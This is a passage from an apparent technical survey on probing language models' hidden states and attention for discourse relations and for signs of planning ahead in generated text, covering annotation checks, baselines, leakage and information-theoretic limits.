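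The risk is greatest when the parser and the model under test are versions of the same model. Gessler and Zeldes trained their Gemma parser by adding small sets of weights to Gemma 4 and leaving most of the original weights unchanged. If a researcher used this parser to label text for a study of Gemma 4, the labels would come from internal states much like those the probe reads. Their encoder-based parser is nearly as accurate and would be a better choice for such a study.

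Even a model from another company may label the text much as the writing model would. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) found nearly twice as many groups of three in text by language models as in text by human experts, with no significant differences among the four models tested. The study concerns how models write rather than how they label, but models with similar writing habits could easily apply similar criteria for what counts as evidence.

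### Checking automatic labels

A researcher can check for most of these problems before training a probe:

1. **Choose the label first.** If the probe will predict whether the next paragraph concedes a point, measure the parser's accuracy on that question. Its score for whole trees is of little use here.
2. **Annotate a sample by hand.** Draw it from the texts that the study will use, with the same model and prompts. Two people should label it independently, without seeing the parser's answers. With 200 labels and an accuracy of 75%, the margin of error is about six points either way. For a relation that occurs only 20 times, it is about 19 points, so rare relations need extra examples.
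3. **Compare the parser with both annotators.** Use the same measure as for the agreement between them, and report short and long spans separately, as well as relations with and without a connective. If the parser fails on long spans, use a more local label.
4. **Run a second program of a different kind.** *On the Influence of Discourse Relations in Persuasive Texts* (2025) combined nine prompted classifiers, first checked against hand-labeled PDTB data, and built five datasets that required different levels of agreement among them. Requiring more agreement should remove some errors, but it also favors relations that are easy to recognize. Include some cases where the programs agree in the hand check, since they may be wrong together.
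5. **Test the finished probe on the hand-labeled sample.** Keep these texts out of its training data. If the probe beats the text-only baseline on the parser's labels but not on the human ones, it has probably learned to predict the parser.

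## What probes find in text the model has already read

Most studies that compare a language model's internal values with discourse annotation use finished texts. The model reads two or more passages, and a probe predicts from its internal values how the passages are related. This is easier than testing for plans, but it is a useful first step, because if a model's internal values did not reflect a concession it had just read, there would be little point in searching them for one it had not yet written.

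### Early probes

In *Examining the rhetorical capacities of neural language models*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2020) parsed 40,833 movie reviews into discourse trees, using a parser trained on news. They reduced each tree to 24 numbers: the counts of 18 relations, four measures of the tree's shape, and the mean and variance of EDU length. They then trained a probe to predict these numbers from the hidden states for the whole review.

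Reviews differ in length, so the probe first has to turn any number of token vectors into a fixed set of values. It uses

A = (XW)ᵀ(XW)

where X has one row for each token, usually with 768 numbers, and W shrinks each row to 10. A has 100 entries, each of which is a sum over all the tokens in the review. A second matrix predicts the 24 features from A. This probe has about 10,000 weights. Without the shrinking step it would have had 14 million, and a good score would have said less about the language model.

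For comparison, Zhu and colleagues replaced the hidden states with fixed word vectors, and then with a random vector for each word. They had scaled every feature to a variance of 1, so always guessing the average should give a squared error of about 1. Random vectors gave 0.72, and the better of two sets of trained word vectors gave 0.70. (Zhu and colleagues report an error of 1,101.5 for guessing, but that figure seems to use the unscaled features. Their figure for EDU length, 128.9, is almost exactly the average variance before scaling.) Random vectors, which carry no meaning, therefore predicted more than a quarter of the variance. Length probably explains much of this, because longer reviews have more relations and deeper trees, and sums over tokens grow with length.

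BERT and similar models, which read a text in both directions, beat these baselines in almost every layer. GPT-2, which reads only from left to right, did worse than random vectors when the researchers averaged its layers. The researchers suggest that rhetorical features depend on what comes after a word as well as what comes before it. That would be discouraging for a study of plans, since the models that write essays today also read from left to right. But the probe may partly explain GPT-2's poor result, because it sums the hidden states of all tokens. The state of an early word reflects only the text up to that word, while later states reflect most of the review.

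Koto, Lau and Baldwin (2021), in *Discourse Probing of Pretrained Language Models*, used expert annotation where they could. They froze seven models, most with about 110 million parameters, and trained a small classifier on each. Three of their seven tasks came from RST: finding EDU boundaries, picking the nucleus and naming the relation. The other four were supplying a missing connective, choosing the next sentence from four candidates, putting shuffled sentences back in order, and choosing the right ending for a four-sentence story.

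Most models picked the correct next sentence at least 80% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Putting sentences in order was much harder. The best rank correlation with the original order was about 0.4, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, and results got worse as the number of sentences rose from three to seven. The classifiers were evidently far better at telling whether two sentences fit together than at recovering the organization of a paragraph.

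GPT-2 again did poorly. The best results came from RoBERTa (a variant of BERT) and the part of BART that reads the input; the part that generates text did worse. Koto and colleagues averaged GPT-2's token vectors over each sentence, so their test may have put GPT-2 at the same disadvantage as the earlier test did.

### Transfer between languages

If a model represents concession itself, rather than the English word "but", a classifier trained on English should also work in other languages. In *Probing Multilingual Language Models for Discourse*, Kurfalı and Östling (2021) trained seven multilingual models on about 17,000 relations from RST-DT and tested them on six other languages. The best model classified 72.9% of relations correctly in English and an average of 53.5% in the other languages, ranging from 44.8% in German to 65.6% in Portuguese. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 54.1%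 in English to an average of 29.4% in the others.

Despite their paper's title, Kurfalı and Östling updated all of these models' weights during training, so the scores measure what a model can learn from English examples, which may be more than it represented beforehand. The differences between languages also reflect differences between treebanks. On PDTB-style relations in translated talks, where annotators had followed one scheme, the same model scored 53.4 on German, slightly above its average of 52.3. The poor RST result for German therefore probably has more to do with the German treebank than with the language.

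### Attention between two passages

Eichin and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, probing 23 left-to-right models on about 224,000 relations from 26 datasets in 13 languages, using their 17 unified classes. Their probe uses attention scores instead of hidden states. Attention is the only path between positions in a transformer, so a model must process the relation between two passages partly through attention.

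Let *a*(*t*, *s*) be the attention that token *t* gives to an earlier token *s* in one attention head, which is one of the separate attention calculations that a layer makes in parallel. For each head, the researchers keep three numbers:

- C = the largest *a*(*t*, *s*) with *s* in the first passage and *t* in the second
- D₁ = the largest *a*(*t*, *s*) with both tokens in the first passage
- D₂ = the largest *a*(*t*, *s*) with both tokens in the second passage

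Suppose the first passage has three tokens and the second has two. In one head, the second passage's tokens attend to the first passage's tokens with weights (0.05, 0.40, 0.10) and (0.02, 0.08, 0.15), so C is 0.40. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads, and at three numbers per head, each pair of passages becomes a list of 3,072 numbers. The probe's only input is this list, which records how strongly the passages connect but not which words they contain.

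The probe has one hidden layer of 512 units. With 3,072 inputs, its first layer alone has about 1.6 million weights, so it can learn a lot from its training data. Training the same probe on arbitrary labels, as a control task, would help show how much. The table gives the average accuracy over the 26 datasets for some of the models.

| Predictor | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 42.0% |
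| Probe on BLOOM | 7.1 billion | 43.8% |
| Probe on Llama 3.2 | 3.2 billion | 49.1% |
| Probe on Llama 3.1 | 70.6 billion | 56.1% |
| Probe on Qwen 2.5 | 72.7 billion | 56.9% |
| Probe on Aya 23 | 35 billion | 58.2% |
| Reference system, one model for all datasets | | 47.9% |
| Reference system, a separate model for each dataset | | 65.7% |

The reference system, DisCoDisCo, is a text-only baseline: a classifier that reads the two passages but has no access to the internal values of the models under study. Fourteen of the 23 probes beat the version trained on all the datasets at once, which is impressive because the probes use only attention scores, not words. But the version trained separately on each dataset beat the best probe by 7.5 points. The first comparison favored the probes because pooling the datasets had hurt the baseline so much, perhaps because the datasets apply even the unified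 labels differently. The separate models also used different encoders, so pooling may not account for the whole gap. Attention scores contain a lot of information about discourse relations, but a classifier can get more from the text itself.

Some of that information comes from the attention inside each passage. When the Aya probe used only the between-passage scores C, its accuracy fell from 58.2% to 53.7%. The attention inside each passage might help by showing what kind of sentence the passage is, such as a condition.

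These results also weaken the case against left-to-right models. Eichin and colleagues directly probed attention from the later passage to the earlier one and found plenty of information, at least in models much larger than GPT-2. Performance depended on the languages a model had learned as well as its size. Aya 23, built for many languages, did better than models twice as large, and a probe trained only on English relations still reached 49% on Spanish and 48% on Portuguese.

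### Relations, layers and positions

Performance differs greatly between relations, which average scores don't show. Eichin and colleagues' probe did best on adversative relations, which include concession, and on enablement. It did consistently badly on evaluation and explanation. It also tended to confuse elaboration, the most common class, with explanation and framing, and it labeled most comparisons as adversative. Researchers studying argument may therefore be able to use a probe to detect when one passage opposes another, but it is much less reliable at detecting when one gives a reason for another.

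Wording may explain part of the pattern. In GUM, adversative relations have a visible signal more often than explanations do. Datasets also differ in how often relations have such a signal. One of the Aya probes scored 76.4% on Thai, where annotators had marked only relations with a connective, and 32.1% on Basque, a language that few of the models support. A probe that mainly detects the model's response to "but" would do well on the easier relations, but its score would be little evidence about argument structure.

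*For What Reason?* (Bhattacharyya and Wein, 2026) examines how models respond to connectives, using pairs of sentences like "John studied hard, so he was able to pass the exam" and its counterpart with "yet" and "unable". In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads as early as layer 3 allowed a probe to predict "able" or "unable" almost perfectly at the word "so" or "yet". With a positive verb like "studied", the connective alone determines the answer. A negative verb, as in a sentence about someone who breaks rules, reverses the pairing, so a probe that handles both kinds also needs information about the verb. Other probes recovered whether the verb, and the clause as a whole, was positive or negative, mostly from heads around layer 10.

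The probes learned from only 130 examples, which ChatGPT had written to a fixed pattern, so it is unclear how far this result extends to ordinary prose. But the larger study by Eichin and colleagues also supports looking at the middle layers. Accuracy rose quickly through the early layers of Aya 23 and leveled off around layers 10 to 15. For Turkish and Thai, it then fell by almost half in the later layers. It makes sense to include the middle layers in a search for plans, although the best layer for recognizing a relation may not be the best one for predicting it.

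Probe accuracy also depends on which token's hidden state the probe reads. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian (2025)* compares coherent stories with versions in which one sentence does not fit. Linear probes could tell the two versions apart about 80% of the time at the end of that sentence. Accuracy was much lower at the end of the story, especially for smaller models. The information may have faded, or it may have stayed in the earlier hidden states, where the model can still use it through attention. If it stayed there, a probe that reads only the last token of a paragraph could miss something that still affects what the model writes.

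Probes can also pick up a model's mistakes. *When Context Misleads (2026)* examines short Dutch texts, including some that are incoherent but seem coherent because of a misleading context. In the last layer of a Dutch version of GPT-2, the hidden states for these misleading texts were closer to those for truly coherent texts than to those for other incoherent ones. Linear probes suggested that the model tracked coherence quite well, with occasional errors that fit the same illusion. If a model misreads a passage this way, a probe that correctly detects the relation the model represents may still be marked wrong because the annotator chose another, so the probe's score can include the model's errors as well as its own.

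### Asking a model directly

A simpler test is to ask a model how two passages are related. Li and Carenini did this with several reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and compared them with systems trained for each task. The table gives the best results for five other tasks in their benchmark. The events and chat scores are F-scores, and the sentence-order scores are the share of sentences put in the right position.

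| Task | Best prompted model | Best trained system |
|---|---|---|
| Order of sentences in short stories | 88.2 | 95.1 |
| Order of sentences in research-grant abstracts | 35.5 | 54.8 |
| Order of events in adjacent sentences | 43.4 | 70.2 |
| Links between messages in a game chat | 66.3 | 77.5 |
| The same links with the right relation | 38.8 | 60.7 |

The story result is a big change from the weak ordering that Koto and colleagues found, although the two studies used different measures and the stories may have been in the newer models' training data. The models still had difficulty with long texts and with naming relations. In the chat task, they built the structure one message at a time, so an early mistake could have caused later ones, but giving them the correct structure at every step helped only a little. The strongest model tested was GPT-5-mini, a small model now well behind the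 best, so the gaps may have narrowed.

A model that represents a relation can still score low here, because answering correctly also requires knowing how a particular group of annotators uses each label. When Li and Carenini asked GPT-5-mini about the function of "otherwise", it was right 35.5% of the time when given only the names of the possible answers, and 71.8% of the time when given a definition and an example for each. In *Japanese Discourse Structure Analysis Based on Segmented Discourse Representation Theory Using LLMs*, a single worked example raised GPT-5.5's score on acknowledgments from 0.55 to 0.76. One example could hardly have improved the model's grasp of conversation that much, so the model probably learned what the annotators meant by the label. This problem affects probes less, because they learn the annotators' usage from thousands of examples.

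### Reading a whole tree from attention

The probes described so far take a pair of passages that annotators have already identified as related. Huber and Carenini (2022), in *Towards Understanding Large-Scale Discourse Structures in Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tried to recover the tree as well, and without training a probe. They assumed that units which attend strongly to each other are close together in the discourse tree. Their method has three steps:

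1. Run the model over the document in overlapping windows, since BERT can take only 512 tokens at a time, and average the attention scores where windows overlap.
2. For each pair of EDUs, average the attention between their tokens in both directions.
3. Find the tree with the highest total score.

Suppose that in one head, the average attention is 0.30 between units 4 and 5 of the Mill Street text, 0.20 between 5 and 6, and 0.25 between 4 and 6. Connecting the three units takes two links. Linking each unit to the one before it gives a total of 0.50, but linking 4 to 5 and 4 to 6 gives 0.55, so the method picks the second pair. This happens to match the annotator's analysis, in which the owners' fear explains their objection and the sales figures are a response to that objection.

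Huber and Carenini repeated this for every attention head and compared the trees with those in RST-DT and GUM. They scored direct links by attachment, which is the share of units linked to the right unit. They scored nested trees by the stricter way of counting spans. Neither score includes relation labels. The simple tree in the table is a chain for the attachment scores and a tree that splits off one unit at a time from the left for the span scores.

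| | Attachment, RST-DT | Attachment, GUM | Spans, RST-DT | Spans, GUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, best head | 45.3 | 45.2 | 35.7 | 33.0 |
| BART, best head | 41.7 | 41.8 | 39.1 | 31.8 |
| BERT with random weights | 13.3 | 12.4 | 25.5 | 23.2 |
| Simple tree | 40.4 | 41.7 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Parser trained on the corpus | 71.2 | 56.7 | 72.0 | 58.6 |

BERT's best head was about five points better than a chain at attachment on RST-DT and 3.5 points better on GUM. BART's best head was practically level with the chain on GUM. The trees of links also looked more like chains than like any other structure Huber and Carenini compared them with. So the method mostly showed that neighboring units go together, which is true of any text.

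The lead is much larger on span scores, at over 20 points for both models, but the baseline is a tree that splits off one unit at a time, which describes almost any document poorly. A version of BERT with random weights scored 25.5 on RST-DT, so BERT's training adds about ten points, which is still substantial. Two other findings suggest that the heads capture some real structure. More than 20% of the correct spans were ones that trained parsers had missed, and the same heads tended to do well after further training on different tasks.

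### Choosing the best head

BERT has 144 attention heads, and the part of BART that Huber and Carenini studied has 192. The table gives the results for the best head, which they could identify only by comparing every head's trees with the annotators'. Selecting a head this way inflates its score, because some heads will do well on a particular set of documents by luck.

By a rough calculation, luck alone could produce around half of BERT's lead over the chain. The RST-DT test articles have about 2,300 links, so if a head's true attachment score is 40%, its measured score has a standard error of about one point (√(0.4 × 0.6 / 2,300), or 0.010). Among 144 independent heads that were all this good, the highest measured score would typically be nearly 43%, about 2.6 standard errors too high. The actual effect could be smaller because heads resemble each other, or larger because links in the same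 article are not independent.

The remedy is to choose the head without looking at the test documents. Li, Huber and colleagues (2023) tried two ways of doing this on STAC, the corpus of game chat, in *Discourse Structure Extraction from Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models in Dialogues*. The first, which needs no annotation, picks the head whose trees have the highest average attention per link, on the assumption that strong links are more likely to be real. The second picks the head that does best on 10, 30 or 50 annotated dialogues, then tests it on different ones.

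A baseline that links every message to the one before it scored 56.8. BART scored 56.6 with an attention head chosen without annotation, 57.4 with one chosen using 50 annotated dialogues, and 57.6 with the best head in hindsight. Li and colleagues then trained BART further to put shuffled dialogues back in order, which raised the score to 57.2 without annotation and 59.3 with 50 annotated dialogues. A fully trained parser scored 73.8. Choosing a head from too few dialogues can give a worse result than the baseline. On dialogues whose links never cross, the baseline scored 62.0, while BART averaged 54.6 with heads chosen from ten dialogues.

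Li and colleagues' best model correctly identified over 80% of the links between neighboring units but only 20% of the others, and almost none that spanned more than six units. Even 20% is an improvement over a chain, which links only neighbors. But a plan for a later part of an essay would probably concern distant parts of the text, where this method is weakest.

### Recognition and anticipation

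All of these studies give the model both related passages. To label the concession in the Mill Street text, Eichin and colleagues' probe would use the attention scores from unit 6, about sales on Oak Street, to the owners' objection in units 4 and 5. The model computes those scores only when it processes unit 6. With BERT, even the hidden states for the objection depend on the reply that follows it.

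The difference is between two questions that a probe could answer:

- Recognition: given what the model computes from passages 1 and 2, how are they related?
- Anticipation: given what it computes from passage 1 alone, how will passage 2 relate to it?

Some tasks that seem to concern later text can be done using text the model has already read. Koto and colleagues' classifiers picked the next sentence or the end of a story from candidates that the model had already processed. Bhattacharyya and Wein's probes predicted "able" or "unable" a few words early, but after the model had read the verb and the connective, which together determine the answer. At the equivalent point in the Mill Street text, just after "but", a reader could predict that some kind of opposition is coming.

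A model can therefore succeed at recognition without having a plan. Model B, which wrote the Mill Street paragraph without representing the reply in advance, could pass every test in these studies as easily as model A, which did represent it. The studies do show that a probe can often read a discourse relation from a model's internal values, so a plan could in principle use the same values.

Eichin and colleagues' D₁ scores could be used to test anticipation, because in a left-to-right model they depend only on text up to the end of the first passage. A probe given only D₁ would have to predict the relation before the model had read the second passage. Eichin and colleagues report results for the between-passage scores and for all three sets together, but not for D₁ alone.

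## Turning a tree into a test of what comes next

To test anticipation, a researcher has to stop the text partway and ask about the rest. The stopping point, called the *anchor*, is usually the last token of an EDU. The probe takes the hidden state at the anchor as input, and a finished discourse tree can supply the labels for the later text. But annotators draw the tree with the whole text in view, so information about later units can leak into parts of the test that should not contain it.

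### Choosing what to predict

At the end of unit 4 in the Mill Street text, the model has just processed "Shop owners object". The tree provides several possible targets.

| Target | Correct answer after unit 4 | Text that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between unit 4 and the next unit | Cause | Unit 5 |
| Whether the next unit is a nucleus or a satellite | Satellite | Unit 5 |
| Number of units left in the current passage (4–6) | Two | Unit 6 and whatever follows it |
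| Role of the unit two ahead | Answers the objection | Unit 6 |

The first target needs a rule for choosing a relation, because an RST tree often joins long spans rather than single units. One option is to find the smallest span that contains the units on both sides of the anchor and use the relation that created that span. When a tree joins two members at a time, this rule gives each gap between units exactly one relation. The five gaps in the Mill Street text get evidence, list, evidence, cause and concession, in that order.

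Even the nearest label may depend on distant text. The relation at the gap after unit 3 is *evidence* because span 4–6 as a whole supports the closure, although units 4 and 5 alone would count against the closure. A probe that predicts this label seems to predict only one unit ahead, but the label depends on unit 6. The *horizon*, the distance from the anchor to the predicted material, should therefore be measured to the last unit on which the label depends.

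The last row of the table is closest to a discourse-level plan. To test whether the state after unit 4 carries the information that the writer will answer the objection, we need many prefixes that end in an objection, including some where the writer never answers it. For example, a news report might mention that shop owners object and then move on to the date of the council vote. If a probe can tell answered from unanswered objections in new texts, the state carries information about the reply before the reply is written.

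*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim et al., 2026) builds a test of this kind for stories. Four models wrote 500 stories each, and another language model marked the main events and recorded whether each one changed a character's inner state, a relationship or the outside world. The anchors are the ends of events, and a horizon of *h* means the *h*th event that has not yet begun. The test excludes anchors with fewer than *h* events remaining. If it had counted a missing event as "no change", the probe could have scored well by detecting that the story was about to end.

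### Leaks from the finished tree

The most serious leak comes from choosing anchors by their labels. Suppose a researcher collects objections by taking every unit that the trees mark as the satellite of a concession. Annotators use that label only when the writer goes on to weigh the point against another, so nearly every objection in the sample has a reply, and the sample misses unanswered objections, which have other labels. It is safer to show annotators only the prefix and ask whether its last unit raises an objection.

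Unit boundaries can also leak information about later text. Unit 4 ends at "object" because a new clause follows. If the writer had continued with "to the plan", the unit would have ended at "plan". Placing anchors only on true boundaries therefore reveals that the unit is over, which may not be clear from the prefix alone.

Punctuation matters for the same reason. Unit 5 ends with a comma after "customers", which shows that the sentence will continue. The inputs to the probe and the text-only baseline should both include the comma, or neither should. Some tokens also contain the first characters of the next passage. Jung and colleagues discard anchors that fall on these tokens and end the baseline's text at the same character as the model's input.

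Measures of position can have a similar flaw. *Argument Collapse* divides each essay into eight equal parts to compare the order of roles across essays. This works well for describing finished essays, but assigning a paragraph to a part requires knowing the essay's total length. A predictor given the part number would therefore know how soon the essay ends. Counting units from the beginning avoids this problem.

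Leaks can also favor the baseline over the probe. One common baseline predicts the next label from the previous ones. If those labels come from the finished tree, they can indicate at unit 4 that a concession is under way, and the hidden state will look poor by comparison. Parsing the prefix by itself fixes this, and will sometimes give a different tree.

### Why the state cannot contain more than the text

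A hidden state cannot contain information about the future that the text lacks, even if a probe avoids all these leaks and beats a text-only baseline.

Let X be the prefix, including any prompt, H the hidden state at its end, and Y the future label. The mutual information I(Y;X) measures how much knowing X reduces one's uncertainty about Y. For a given model, X completely determines H, so anyone who already has X learns nothing more from H. In symbols, I(Y;H|X) = 0. The information that X and H together carry about Y can be split in two ways:

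I(Y;X,H) = I(Y;X) + I(Y;H|X) = I(Y;X)

I(Y;X,H) = I(Y;H) + I(Y;X|H) ≥ I(Y;H)

The inequality in the second line holds because mutual information is never negative. The left sides are the same, so

I(Y;H) ≤ I(Y;X)

This is a case of the *data processing inequality*. It also applies when the model writes the continuation itself, because the random choices that decide Y come after the anchor and H contains no information about them. The result can also be seen without algebra, since an ideal text-only predictor could run a copy of the model on the prefix and obtain H.

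Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that if no two inputs produce the same vectors, the text can in principle be recovered from the vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about a linguistic label as the text does. They concluded that a perfect probe would reveal something about language but nothing about the model's representations.

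They assumed that the vectors were unique, which was a mild assumption. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) have since proved it for standard left-to-right transformers in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. Different prompts almost surely give different final states at the last token, and the researchers found no exception in billions of comparisons across six models. Heavy rounding of the numbers can break the guarantee. The proof covers networks with random weights as well as trained ones, so in theory an untrained network's state after "Shop owners object" contains as much information about the coming reply as the state of the best model available.

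Probes do not always extract all the information in a model's representations. Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with simple word vectors at predicting parts of speech, and BERT did better in only five of eleven languages. In several others its measured advantage was negative. This is impossible in theory, because BERT's vectors also identify the word, so the probes must have missed some of the information. Similarly, when a hidden-state probe beats a text-only baseline, the result shows that one imperfect predictor did better than another.

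### Usable information

A probe and its baseline can still be compared by how much each gets out of its input. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code. The messages contain full information about an opponent's plans, but it is of no use to someone who cannot decrypt them. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes:

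usable information from X about Y = loss(Y) − loss(Y|X)

Here loss(Y|X) is the lowest average value of −log₂ *p* that any predictor in V can reach, where *p* is the probability it gives to the correct label. loss(Y) is the same quantity when the predictor does not see X. If V contains every possible predictor, their difference is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, the data processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information, as decryption does.

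Suppose writers answer a point if and only if it opposes their own side. Let *s* be +1 if the writer favors the closure and −1 if not, and let *t* be +1 if the last unit favors it and −1 if not. The four combinations of *s* and *t* are equally common.

| Writer's side *s* | Last unit *t* | Product *s* × *t* | Will the writer answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | No |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | Yes |
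| −1 | +1 | −1 | Yes |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | No |

A linear probe that receives only *s* and *t* can do no better than 50:50 on every row, because any weight that helps on one row hurts on another, so it gets 0 bits of usable information. If the hidden state also contains the product, a linear probe can predict the answer every time and gets 1 bit. The product adds nothing to the total information, since it can be computed from *s* and *t*, but it is usable because the model has already done the multiplication that a linear probe can't do.

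A lead over a text-only baseline can't show more than this, and this isn't enough to count as a plan. The product means "this point opposes the writer's side", which is a fact about text the model has already processed. Model B could compute it as easily as model A, even though model B has no representation of the reply until the objection has appeared.

A poor score is also ambiguous. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation can hold a lot of information about a label in a form so nonlinear that a simple predictor can extract little of it.

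Most studies subtract the baseline's score from the probe's. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, show why this can mislead. Suppose that a text-only baseline B is right about 70% of replies, a probe on the hidden state about 65%, and a probe that receives both about 80%. Then

- score(H) − score(B) = −5 points
- score(B and H together) − score(B) = +10 points

The first measure scores the hidden state below the baseline, while the second shows that it adds information the baseline lacks. In a language model called ELMo, the first measure, simple subtraction, showed usable information about parts of speech falling from 0.20 bits in one layer to 0.16 in the next. By the second measure it fell only from 0.22 to 0.20, so most of what the later layer lost was information the word itself already reveals.

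The second measure suits a search for plans because a state can represent an unusual turn in an argument without representing the routine turns that a baseline can guess.

Researchers disagree about how complex a probe should be. Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best-performing probe because it gives the closest estimate of the total information. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about how the model encodes a property. The second view seems more useful here, since the inequality already answers the question about total information. Comparing a linear probe on the hidden state with the strongest feasible text-only baseline makes it least likely that the probe itself computes the continuation.

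### What each control rules out

Several simpler explanations can account for a good score, and each needs its own control.

| Control | What it uses | What a lead over it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Label frequency | How common each label is in the training data | The probe scores well only because most objections get a reply |
| Position | The number of units and tokens so far | The state records only how far the text has progressed |
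| Previous labels | A tree of the prefix alone | The state records only the usual order of roles |
| Text embedding | A vector for the prefix from a separate model | The subject and wording are enough for an ordinary text encoder |
| Explicit cues | Phrases such as "on the one hand" | The writer has already announced what is coming |
| Untrained model | States from the same network with random weights | The network's design and the probe are enough without training |
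| Control task | The same states with arbitrary labels | The probe is merely memorizing |

The text embedding usually matters most. Jung and colleagues use two main versions. One embeds the whole prefix, and the other averages separate vectors for its successive parts. Each has 3,072 numbers, which brings it closer to the size of a hidden state, and goes through the same training as the probe. They also test the last three sentences alone, word counts, and length.

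Their baselines leave out the prompt, which is harmless because every story had the same one ("Write a long story"). If the prompts differ, leaving them out is a serious mistake. Model C, which follows an outline in its prompt, would then appear to anticipate the reply even though its state only reflected the user's instructions.

An even stricter baseline is a second language model that reads the same prompt and prefix. *Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) trained programs to forecast a model's average hidden state over an answer it had not yet begun. Forecasts for Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 were only slightly less accurate when the program was given the older Qwen 2.5's hidden states for the prompt instead of the target model's own. This is useful for forecasting with little compute, but it is a warning for studies of plans, because much of the information about later text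 in a hidden state is evidently available to any capable model that reads the prompt.

Explicit cues are easy to overlook because they aren't always connectives. If unit 4 had read "Shop owners object, of course", most readers would expect a rebuttal. Researchers can report results separately for prefixes with and without such phrases, though any list of phrases will miss some.

Another control compares the trained model with an untrained network to show what training contributed. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the untrained network's states lose no information about the text, so any difference between the two must be in how usable that information is. Such a difference would not show that the model plans, because training could have taught it only to follow the text so far.

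### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019) designed the controls in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* for labels on single words. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes the method as giving each word in the vocabulary a random label, then relabeling the whole corpus to match, so that "walk" might be labeled an adverb wherever it occurs. The probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones is its *selectivity*. A probe with low selectivity may have learned a list of words rather than anything about grammar.

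Anchors in an essay do not repeat the way words do, so the control must be based on something else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) bases its controls on position. Its probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Transplants succeed more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. The probes with real labels beat those with shuffled labels in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

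The shuffled version also works well for discourse. A researcher would take a set of objections that all come at the fourth unit and shuffle the labels "answered" and "unanswered" among them. A probe that had learned only how often writers answer an objection at that point would do as well on the shuffled labels as on the original ones.

Control tasks also have weaknesses. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a probe that seemed selective by other tests scored 74.48% on random word labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. The random labels depended on the word, which the representation contained, so the probe was not relying on memory alone. Pimentel and colleagues add that memorizing is part of knowing a language and should not automatically count against a probe. Selectivity also does not measure whether the text alone would have predicted the label, so it cannot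 replace a text-only baseline.

### Splitting the data

Anchors from one document must not appear in both the training and the test data. In the Mill Street text, the ends of units 4 and 5 have nearly the same prefix and the same outcome, so a probe trained on one could predict the other correctly from the street name. Jung and colleagues put all of a story's anchors in the same split, with 300 stories per model for training, 100 for choosing settings and 100 for testing. They also give every story the same total weight so that long stories don't dominate the result.

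Splitting model-written essays by document may not be enough, because two essays on the same question may be close to duplicates. In the New York Times debates in *Argument Collapse*, 3.4% of the models' main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 65.3% of the human writers'. All the essays on a question should therefore go on the same side of the split.

### The fixed order of model essays

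The order of paragraphs in essays written by models shows why the simple baselines are necessary. *Argument Collapse* gives each paragraph a role, such as thesis, support, concession, rebuttal or proposal, and counts how often each role follows another. Models go from support straight to a proposal more often than human writers do, both in the *New York Times* set (29.4% against 12.3%) and in the *Boston Review* set, where the essays are longer (17.7% against 7.2%).

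The previous role does not always predict the next one better in model essays than in human essays. In the New York Times set, the most common role after support is more support, at 36.0% for models and 50.5% for people, so a baseline that always guessed "support" after support would do better on the human essays. The model essays are regular more in where each role occurs, such as the proposal at the end, than in which role follows which. A study that controlled for the previous role but not for position could therefore conclude that the hidden state encodes an upcoming proposal when it encodes only that the essay has reached its usual length.

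Mixing human and model essays in one data set creates another shortcut. If a state encoded only that the prefix sounds like a language model, the probe would be right to raise its estimated chance of a proposal after support from 12.3% to 29.4%. Its score would improve without any information about the particular argument.

The cleanest remedy is to compare anchors at the same paragraph number, with the same roles before them, that lead to different continuations.

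Predictable writing also complicates comparisons between models. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) trained linear probes to predict tokens up to three steps beyond the next one in text written by two versions of Llama 2. The probes were more accurate for the version trained further on human feedback, and the paper's explanation is that that version's text is more predictable. Similarly, a chat model could score higher than its base model on a test of discourse-level plans just because it writes more conventional essays.

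Accuracy can rise with position even when the content has no natural order. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, asked two models for 60 guesses at the heights of random people. Late in the list, the hidden states explained nearly 80% of the variance in numbers eight tokens ahead for one model, and almost all of it for the other. Yan and colleagues infer that a model follows its plans more closely as its own text fills the context. But they always took the most probable token, which tends to produce repetition, and they had no text-only baseline, so the earlier numbers might have predicted the later ones as well as the hidden states did.

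### Many continuations from one prefix

The comparisons so far use one continuation per prefix. When a model writes the text, it could have continued each prefix in many other ways. Suppose a researcher runs the model 20 times from the end of unit 4, and 12 of the continuations answer the objection. A probe that puts the chance of a reply at 0.6 matches the sample exactly. It would be right only 60% of the time if judged against a single continuation, and no other probe could be expected to do better.

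Resampling therefore helps distinguish a bad probe from prefixes that leave the next move uncertain. If the chances of a reply after three prefixes are 60%, 95% and 50%, the best possible accuracy is the average probability of the more likely outcome after each prefix, or about 68%. A probe that scores 68% on those prefixes can't be improved, although the score looks mediocre.

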